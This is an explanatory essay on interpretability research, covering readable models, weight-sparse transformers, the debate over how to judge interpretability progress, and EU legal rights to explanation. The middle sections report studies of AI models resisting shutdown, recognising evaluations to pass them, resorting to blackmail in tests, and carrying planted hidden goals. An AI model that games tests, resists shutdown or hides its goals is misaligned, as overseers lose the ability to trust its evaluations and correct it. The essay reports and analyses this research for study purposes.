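Rich Caruana and colleagues described a famous medical case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the best predictions. Another method produced rules that people could read, one of which assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma.

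In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die despite intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 11% of other patients die with ordinary care. A model that predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma matches the records and would pass a test on new records from the same hospitals. But a doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs to know the risk without intensive care, and for that the model's prediction is badly wrong.

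The network had presumably learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they feared it had learned similar patterns that no readable rule had exposed. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia data, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs, and it predicted about as well as the opaque models they tried. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with other surprising ones, and doctors could correct a single graph without changing the rest.

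The asthma rule faithfully stated what the model computed, but it was useful only because someone knew how hospitals treat asthma. A reader without that knowledge might have mistaken it for a medical discovery. The people who overpriced the three-bathroom apartment could also see the formula, and it still misled them.

Even so, the additive model gave doctors a complete list of graphs to check, which a post hoc explanation of a single prediction does not provide. A doctor can go through the graphs one by one to look for faults that nobody suspects. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, post hoc explanations were ineffective for finding such faults.

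Finding the pattern is not enough to repair the model. If the developers delete the asthma column and train again, the new model may learn the same pattern from another column, such as the patient's medication. To estimate the risk for patients treated at home, the developers need evidence about such patients.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

It might seem a lucky accident that simple models do so well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer an explanation that does not require the world itself to be simple. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set of a class of models *F* is

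{ *f* in *F* : error of *f* ≤ error of the best model in *F* + *θ* }

where the errors are those on the training data and *θ* is the small loss of accuracy that somebody is prepared to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the models in *F* that belong to this set.

The argument is that a large set probably contains a model simple enough to read. Suppose that a class of models includes *n* simple ones, scattered through it at random. The chance that none of them is in the Rashomon set is then roughly

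(1 − Rashomon ratio)ⁿ

With 500 simple models and a ratio of 1%, the chance that none of them is accurate is less than 1%, so an accurate simple model almost certainly exists. With a ratio of 0.01%, that chance is about 95%, so there is probably no such model.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not scattered at random, and they also prove a more realistic theorem with two conditions. Every accurate model in the larger class must have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model must cause only a small change in its error. If both conditions hold and the Rashomon set is wide enough, it must contain simple models, and the guaranteed minimum number grows with the size of the set.

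The argument fails if the simple models lie far from the accurate ones. Take the "exclusive or" task, in which the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. An additive model would need

*g₁*(on) + *g₂*(off) = 1 and *g₁*(off) + *g₂*(on) = 1

so the four terms would have to add up to 2. But it would also need

*g₁*(on) + *g₂*(on) = 0 and *g₁*(off) + *g₂*(off) = 0

so the same four terms would have to add up to 0. No additive model can do the task, however many neural networks can. A short rule list can do it easily, so the lack of one kind of readable model does not rule out another.

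People can seldom check the theorem's conditions, and nobody yet has the data needed to measure a model's accuracy on future cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect test, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also recommends. A developer trains several very different kinds of model, and if they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. On photographs, neural networks do much better than other methods, so the test gives no such reason to search. Even when a simple model exists, finding it may take a lot of computing.

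A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for the people being judged, because the prediction about them can depend on which model is chosen. In some of the ten runs on the Broward County data, CORELS added a rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences. That list would predict a new charge for a 24-year-old with two offences and the shorter list would not, although both came from overlapping samples of the same records. Each list is a faithful explanation of its own prediction, but a defendant could fairly ask why the court chose one list over the other.

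### When a readable form is not enough

A model can have a readable form and still be too large to read. A decision tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have 2²⁰ endpoints, more than a million. Boosted ensembles have a similar problem. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that people can read each tree, but that the prediction comes from many trees together.

Rudin responds that developers should limit a model's size as well as its form, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. CORELS, for example, does this by penalizing each rule. She adds that older methods sometimes use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate, so some trees are unreadable only because they were built badly. Even a huge tree has an advantage over a network for the person it judges. A refused applicant can follow her 20 answers through the tree and see exactly how it reached the decision,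 though this is much less help to an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats everybody.

Limiting a model's size does not make it readable when it works on photographs, because even a short formula about single pixels would mean nothing to people. Some developers therefore put readable steps inside a network. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, the network first scores an image for each of several named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. It then makes its diagnosis from these scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur score can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

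However, a score can carry information about more than the concept it is named after, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose that the score for bone spurs is 0.91 in images from one hospital and 0.93 in images from another. A doctor would read both as "almost certainly present". But if patients at the second hospital are more often ill, the final step can learn to treat 0.93 as a sign of disease. The model is then using the hospital to predict disease, although the doctor sees only scores for features of the bones.

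Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to yes or no, which turns both 0.91 and 0.93 into "yes". If accuracy then falls sharply, the model may have relied on hidden information, though it may also have made legitimate use of uncertainty about the concept. Developers can also train an equally flexible final step on concept labels from experts. If the original model predicts much better, its scores probably contain information that the labels do not. Jacovi and Goldberg demanded this kind of verification for any model described as inherently interpretable.

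For images, Rudin favours prototype networks, which compare parts of a new photograph with parts of their training images, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow, and add up the similarities to choose a label. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. People can follow the sum, but the network still determines what counts as similar. Someone who sees that the network matched two throats cannot tell whether it compared their colour, texture or something else.

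A more basic problem with explanations that add concepts afterwards is that the network may not use those concepts. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tested methods that find concepts by compressing a finished network's activity into a few recurring patterns. They took images that the network had classified correctly, replaced its activity with a version rebuilt from the concepts, and let the network finish its calculation. With one earlier method, only 40% of the pictures of trains still got the right label. Their own method, which adds a penalty for concepts that alter the predictions, kept every label right. This makes the concepts a better guide to the network's outputs, but the network could still reach those outputs by other steps.

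### Language models with most connections removed

A short list of rules can't replace a language model, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried instead to train language models whose internal parts are easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections, training favors models that keep each concept in one place.

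The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held every other part of the model at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit seriously damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not easily compensate for its loss.

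The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average serves as a sign of a list within a list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two brackets. If the list is longer and the same two brackets are spread over 20 pieces, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from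 the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and their tests confirmed it. Long lists also caused the mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This explanation of internal steps was useful as well as faithful, because it led the researchers to a fault they could demonstrate.

These successes are not typical of everything the models do. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and studied each by hand for about a day. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of the OpenAI team, contrasts the new circuits with the much larger one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team built new models to be easier to understand instead of explaining an existing one.

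Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the total size stays the same, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones, partly because computer chips are much faster at multiplying full blocks of numbers than scattered ones. Making language models readable therefore does reduce their ability, whether or not the same is true of models for tabular data.

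*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weight-sparse models one weight at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a much larger fraction than in ordinary models. The models in this study are also small. Pythia-70m, one of the ordinary models used for comparison, has about 70 million weights.

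Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to understand an ordinary one. The ordinary model was already trained, so they trained only the sparse one and a set of "bridges", which translate the activity at each stage of one model into activity for the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one. They then translated this change and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

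Used in this way, the sparse model is a post hoc explanation of the ordinary one, and being readable does not guarantee that it is faithful. The experiments suggest that both models represent the type of quotation mark, but not that they use this information in the same steps.

### Where developers have a choice

A court that predicts new charges or a lender with a table of ordinary financial records has a real choice between a readable model and an opaque one. If the readable model is as accurate, there is little reason to prefer the opaque one, except that its owner may profit from secrecy. A readable model can also provide the explanations that post hoc methods give. The first lender could calculate the counterfactual about 3,000 more in income directly from its formula, and an applicant with the formula could check it.

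If the opaque model is more accurate, the lender has to weigh the extra accuracy against the benefits of a readable model. One percentage point over 100,000 applications means 1,000 fewer wrong decisions, and giving that up is hard to justify if nobody reads the readable model. But accuracy is measured on past records, and the pneumonia case shows that a model can predict those correctly and still lead to harmful decisions. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem, which would at least show whether the opaque model is more accurate.

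A company that wants a system to summarise contracts or answer questions in ordinary language has no comparable readable option. The weight-sparse models are far too limited for this, so the company must use an opaque model or do without the system. Anyone who explains one of the opaque model's answers needs evidence that the explanation matches what the model computed, and separate evidence that it helps the people who receive it. A published rule list states exactly what the model computes, but only a trial with judges can show whether reading the rules leads to better decisions.

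## How interpretability researchers judge their own progress

Interpretability researchers find it hard to judge their progress because nobody has a complete explanation of a large model to compare theirs with. Two essays from December 2025 gave different advice. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should judge a method by what they can do with it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of understanding networks completely and proposed tracking progress by measuring how well researchers understand them.

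### Why one team stopped trying to explain everything

To reverse-engineer a network is to work out the algorithm it runs, as researchers did for the small network that learned the arithmetic of a clock face. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue this goal for language models but moved away from it during 2025. They were disappointed with the progress, both their own and other people's, and they saw several obstacles:

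- Networks seem to spread concepts over many neurons, and sometimes over several layers, so researchers can't study the parts one at a time.
- A modern system writes long chains of thought, chooses its words partly at random and uses outside tools. An account of how it picks one word explains little of this.
- Sparse autoencoders never rebuild a model's activity perfectly, and the remaining error shows no sign of going away.
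- When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often make up for it, which makes the result hard to interpret.

The team adds that models built to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the most capable ones.

Models had also begun to sometimes recognise tests, cheat on tasks or resist being shut down, so researchers could study behaviour they previously had to imagine. Several useful results had come from a very incomplete understanding of such models. The team regards complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might prove useful, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere. More controversially, it claims that ambitious work should be judged like any other, by whether it helps people with a task rather than by how closely it approximates the model's activity.

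This disagreement is partly about time. The team mainly wants artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) to turn out well, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It accepts that people who expect that technology much later will feel less urgency. But it thinks even scientists with no practical aim should check their insights against an objective task, because an idea can be satisfying without being true.

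### How a proxy task works

Google DeepMind's researchers start with a goal that they can't test directly, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. They then look for a proxy task, which they can try on a current model to check whether they are getting closer to the goal. In this case, they could take a model that already behaves differently when tested and try to stop it from doing so. They consider a proxy task good only if success would convince them that they had made progress towards the larger goal.

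A bad proxy can lead researchers to favor the wrong method. The team imagines a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do well on a test where every lying model writes such a sentence, but fail on a model that lies without writing one. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could score well on the proxy without meeting the goal.

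They also advise trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before the end. It could disable the shutdown program, and sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

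A chain of thought can leave out the real cause of an answer, so reading it would not have been enough. Changing the prompt provided a separate test, because a model trying to preserve itself should have kept resisting. But a model that suspected it was being tested might also have complied, so the experiment supports the harmless explanation without proving it. The team did not have to look inside the network, and it thinks that methods that do so are not inherently more rigorous than other methods.

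### Sparse autoencoders and a score nobody could interpret

The Google DeepMind team's main example of research without a good proxy is its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they could turn any of a model's internal activity into features people could read. Researchers compared designs by how well the model worked when the autoencoder's rebuilt activity replaced the original, for a given number of active features. Newer designs scored better, but the team couldn't say what the improvement meant. A perfect score would have been a great achievement, but nobody knew how low an imperfect autoencoder's error had to be for it to be useful.

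A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that the features match the model's own steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an autoencoder may rebuild the model's activity with a different algorithm from the one the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues later confirmed by experiment that autoencoders can rebuild activity well and still miss most of the features behind it.

The team learned more from proxy tasks. Contrary to its prediction, a probe based on a few readable features generally did not handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, mentions a similar result on AxBench, a set of tests on which autoencoders did worse than even simple methods.

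Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Some researchers studying false answers came across features that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent facts instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. The team concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovery, but that collecting examples works better when researchers already know what they are looking for. It therefore gave autoencoders a lower priority.

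This is good evidence that the old score did not predict usefulness. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because an autoencoder could describe a model's activity correctly and still be a poor tool for removing knowledge.

### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misbehaviour on the model and found a rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested and then chose the most ethical action to pass, so the tests were measuring its ability to recognise them.

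Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly suppressed this recognition with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity. They obtained the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In outline, the method is

steering vector = activity on a prompt that suggests a test − activity on a prompt that does not

new activity = old activity − *α* × steering vector

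where *α* sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this much simpler method.

The researchers knew little about how the model recognised tests or how that affected its choices, but they could still see that the 0% figure was unreliable. Google DeepMind therefore treats the case as evidence that partial understanding can be enough.

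The 8% is harder to interpret. It could be how often the model misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real, or the vector could have disturbed something else. The team calls this a central difficulty of such work. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it resort to blackmail, one of the kinds of misbehaviour in the tests. Those vectors may have removed only the remarks and left the model's recognition of the test in place, or the vector behind the 8% may have done more than remove recognition. Researchers could not resolve this by choosing the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, because they would be selecting for the result they were supposed to measure. The team recommends adjusting the vector only until it suppresses recognition, and then measuring the rate of misbehaviour.

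### Finding a goal that somebody else planted

A proxy task can also test understanding. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers who didn't know the goal to discover it. To succeed, a team had to identify the goal correctly, and the organisers could check its answer because they knew the goal. Lowering an autoencoder's error or making the model behave better would not have been enough. The teams used different techniques, so the organisers could also compare them.

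That known answer is also the main limitation, because a goal that arises by itself in a future model might be easier or harder to find than a planted one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the exercise as a stand-in for detecting such a goal. Auditors can also find the planted goal without knowing much about the mechanism behind it. The same survey mentions research in which a tool that translates internal activity into words gave automated auditors no clear advantage over studying the model's behaviour. Anthropic's exercise with natural language autoencoders had a different result, so the value of looking inside a model probably depends on the tool and the fault.

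Google DeepMind accepts any risky prediction as a proxy task when the aim is understanding. In a project it supervised, researchers compared a language model with a version given extra training in reasoning. The two differed most at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those that start with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. When the researchers wrote "Wait" for the original model, it was also fairly good at going back. They guessed that it already had this skill but failed to use it at the right times. They tested this by letting the original model write the text and using the trained version only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained version's advantage.

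This experiment could have failed, and its success supports a claim about what training had changed. It doesn't show how either model carries out the step of going back. An engineer may not need to know that, but a researcher who wants the whole algorithm still has most of it to find.

### The case for complete understanding

Gao gives two reasons for wanting more. The first is that different internal causes can produce the same behaviour. A model may behave well because it has good aims, or because it has other aims and is waiting for a better opportunity. He compares outside tests to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message rules out a few possibilities, but the programmer can easily form a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets her stop the program and inspect its state, may reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

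The Gemini experiment shows that outside tests can sometimes separate such causes. But the Sonnet 4.5 case shows that these tests become less reliable when a model recognises them. A model that is waiting for an opportunity would also have a reason to behave well in any test it recognised.

Gao's second reason is that future systems will probably be very different from present ones, and people who know why a method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working. For example, the steering vector's success on one model gives little indication of whether a similar vector will work on a successor that recognises tests differently. Google DeepMind answers that trying methods on the best current model is one of the best ways to predict what will work later. That may be true, but past successes don't show when a method will start to fail.

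Like the pragmatists, Gao wants researchers to use measurements to correct their work often. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes two kinds of measurement. To test a description of a feature, researchers can use it to predict the feature's activity, replace the real activity with the predictions, and check whether the model performs as well as before. To test a circuit, they can check whether it is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, using interventions that test this more strictly than the usual faithfulness scores do.

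Gao admits that the strictest measures researchers can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. Such measures can't rank techniques, and Jacovi and Goldberg made the same complaint about treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Gao proposes starting with weaker measures and tightening them as techniques improve. He sees a weak incentive to adopt stricter measures, because a team that does so may do better work and publish results that look no more impressive than older ones. He also admits that a neuron picked at random from one of his own team's weight-sparse models is generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

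Even an explanation that passed a strict test might not be final. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of small networks that learned group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes adding numbers on a clock face. Researchers proposed an algorithm for these networks in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. The explanations improved, as they normally do in science. But if it took three attempts to explain networks this small, it will be hard to know when anyone has completely understood a large one.

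### How much one person would have to know

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that complete understanding is possible even in principle. They argued that if the goal is for a person to be able to answer any question about a model, that person would have to know all the detail the model has learned from the world, which no human can.

One objection to looking up only the details relevant to each question is that a researcher's answer is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. If she has examined 30% of a model's computations and found no sign of deception, the other 70% could still contain it, so she must examine everything to be sure.

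Gao's supporters could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The reader thinks these would also be difficult to get in practice, because networks compensate for parts that researchers remove, and asks why anyone should still call such a modest goal ambitious. This seems a fair criticism of the word "fully", but a weaker objection to the research itself, which the reader wants to continue. Physicists can explain how a gas behaves without tracking every molecule, and knowing most of a network's algorithm could still be far more valuable than knowing one steering vector. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but argues that it is worth attempting because success would be so valuable.

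Another reply raises a difficulty for the pragmatists: if developers use a sign of misbehaviour inside a model to decide which versions to keep, they may gradually select models that still misbehave but no longer show the sign. Researchers who understood the cause could correct it directly, and a fuller explanation might be harder for a model to evade. Nobody in the discussion offered an experiment on this point, so it is a reason to continue both kinds of research but doesn't show that either is better.

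### When success on a task carries over

Joshi and colleagues replied to the pragmatic position in February 2026. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider claim only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the real goal. Suppose, for example, that one version of the imagined lie detector responds to written admissions and another to lying itself, and both catch 95 of 100 lies in a test where every liar admits the lie in writing. Their equal scores give no reason to expect either detector to work on a model that lies without admitting it in writing. A single good test with liars of that kind would distinguish the two detectors.

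They interpret the failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data in the same way. The training data did not determine which features would remain reliable elsewhere, so the failure was predictable, and they see it as a reason to improve autoencoders instead of abandoning them. They also note that a steering vector that changes a model's behaviour may mix several concepts or work by a route the model does not normally take. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment therefore supports a claim about the effect of subtracting one vector, but not the claim that researchers had found the model's belief that it was in a test.

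Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often a claim's wording goes beyond its evidence. They compared the evidence for each claim, such as a correlation or an intervention, with the kind of evidence its wording would require. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how strongly readers interpret words like "encodes". The researchers acknowledge that such words may only be a habit of the field, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

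Google DeepMind's advice to test methods on different data already addresses part of this criticism. Joshi and colleagues add the demand that researchers state which other explanations their test has ruled out. This would make a proxy task more informative, although nobody can run the decisive test on a model that does not yet exist.

Both camps want tests that an explanation can fail. Gao would accept a score for how well a description replaces part of a network, even if nobody has a use for the description yet. The pragmatists would reject such a score, because they spent a year improving a roughly similar one and learned little from it. The study of the weight-sparse model that miscounted brackets in long lists comes close to satisfying both camps, because a complete description of a circuit led to a correct prediction about the model's behaviour. Still, Google DeepMind holds work on very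 small models to a higher standard, because it may only uncover oddities that larger models don't have.

### A neuron for cats, cars and pool tables

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that complete understanding may be much closer than either camp had assumed. The essay is about polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things.

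Many researchers attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* explains that the two are different. If there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts, but this can also happen without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two concepts, and the first concept produces the activity (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Cammarata disputes both the usual description of neurons and the claim that superposition causes polysemanticity.

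His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In 2020 he and his colleagues presented it as a neuron for both cats and cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes him describing how he looked at images he had seen hundreds of times and asked for the first time what single thing they might have in common.

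The new description predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a news summary, reports that round shapes suppress it. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This claim is more modest than saying it was never a cat-and-car neuron. Researchers could test how much the shape explains by showing the network equally sharp V shapes with and without a cat's fur and eyes.

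Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures of meanings in neurons grow out of a single meaning. A neuron in a language model that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to both "pr" and meaningless strings in web addresses, until he decoded the strings and found words containing "pr". He concludes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it can simply mean that nobody has found a good description yet.

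That warning is useful, but auditors can also make the opposite mistake and see a shared theme where there is none, since a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two things. The essay describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than an expensive one. Such a specific description could be right, or it could just fit the examples somebody happened to see. A control like the one Heap and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders would help distinguish the two. Auditors could receive some sets of examples from single neurons and others mixed from several neurons, without knowing which were which. If they found "one main job" nearly as often in the mixed sets, the label would be little evidence that a neuron has one.

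### Why 90% is not an improvement on 1.7%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, so positive and negative activity count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. Some reports compare these figures with a project he began at OpenAI in 2023, which could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. Mowshowitz warns in thezvi that the two results are not directly comparable.

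The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since re-examined that model using modern AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons, and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. Both figures are for the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Sampling error explains little of it, since it is about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

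In the 2023 method described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one language model writes a description of a neuron, and a second uses only that description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The score depends on how closely the predictions match the actual activity. "One main job" is a looser standard because it allows for minor other responses. For example, an invented neuron's strongest responses might nearly all be to pointed shapes, while its many weaker responses follow no pattern that anyone can see. An auditor could reasonably say that this neuron has one main job, but it would fail the older test because predictions of all its activity based on the label "pointed shapes" would often be wrong.

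Part of the rise may therefore come from better tools and descriptions, and part from an easier test. Working out how much each contributed would require applying the same test to both sets of descriptions. Some researchers also still held the ordinary view of neurons before the essay. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assumed that neurons in language models commonly respond to several distinct concepts, and built a system of cooperating AI agents to describe them.

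Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries about completeness, Hindustan Times reports. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. A correct label for every neuron would therefore not reveal what the neurons do in combination, which is also the point of the reply to Gao.

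Cammarata instead expects each neuron people understand to narrow down the possible roles of its neighbours, as in a crossword. If so, a network could become easier to explain as the work goes on. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball welcomed the essay but warned that Cammarata could be right about his discovery and wrong about what it means.

The two camps would test Cammarata's labels differently. Using Gao's method, one camp would replace the neurons' real activity with activity predicted from the labels and measure how much of Qwen3-32B's ability remains. The pragmatists would ask auditors to find a planted goal with and without the labels. The labels could pass one test and fail the other, for instance if they captured only the neurons' strongest responses, which might be too little for Gao's test but enough to expose the goal. Cammarata calls his essay a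 working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper, which had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute.

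## What law and medicine require of an explanation

Researchers can choose how to test an explanation, but a company that turns someone down may be legally required to give them one. A court or regulator may then have to decide whether that explanation was good enough.

### A refused phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy.

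The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company bases a significant decision solely on automated processing. A credit agency's score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. In one case, Dun & Bradstreet told a woman identified as CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the remaining information.

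CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order, but a court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. The city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, so CK took the city to court, and that court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

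The second court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. It held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the calculation. A bare formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the agency might meet its duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

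The Court partly relied on translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information and the Spanish and Polish ones require important information, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. It also relied on the purpose of the right. The GDPR allows people to contest an automated decision, and they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for it.

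The words "actually applied" mean that a clear description of the wrong calculation would not be enough. This mattered here because the agency's information did not fit the refusal. The Court held that if the agency had used a different profile, it must explain how it arrived at that profile and why the result differed from the score it sent her.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance for every case. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

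This partly answers the Austrian court's worry that companies could give false explanations that nobody could check. But the Court of Justice did not require the agency to give CK everything on the expert's list. A person who receives a false but believable explanation may also never ask a judge to check it. CK had a reason to ask because the explanation she received contradicted the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

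The EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation, in Article 86. The compliance company Prighter reproduces its wording in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right has three conditions:

- An organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for judging creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Critical infrastructure, point 2 of the annex, is excluded.
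- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes with a model's help, such as when a bank employee reads a credit score and then refuses a loan. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Its wording may require less detail about the model than the GDPR does, because a bank could describe how the score affected its decision without explaining how the model calculated the score.

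It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. On 27 July, the amending law *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

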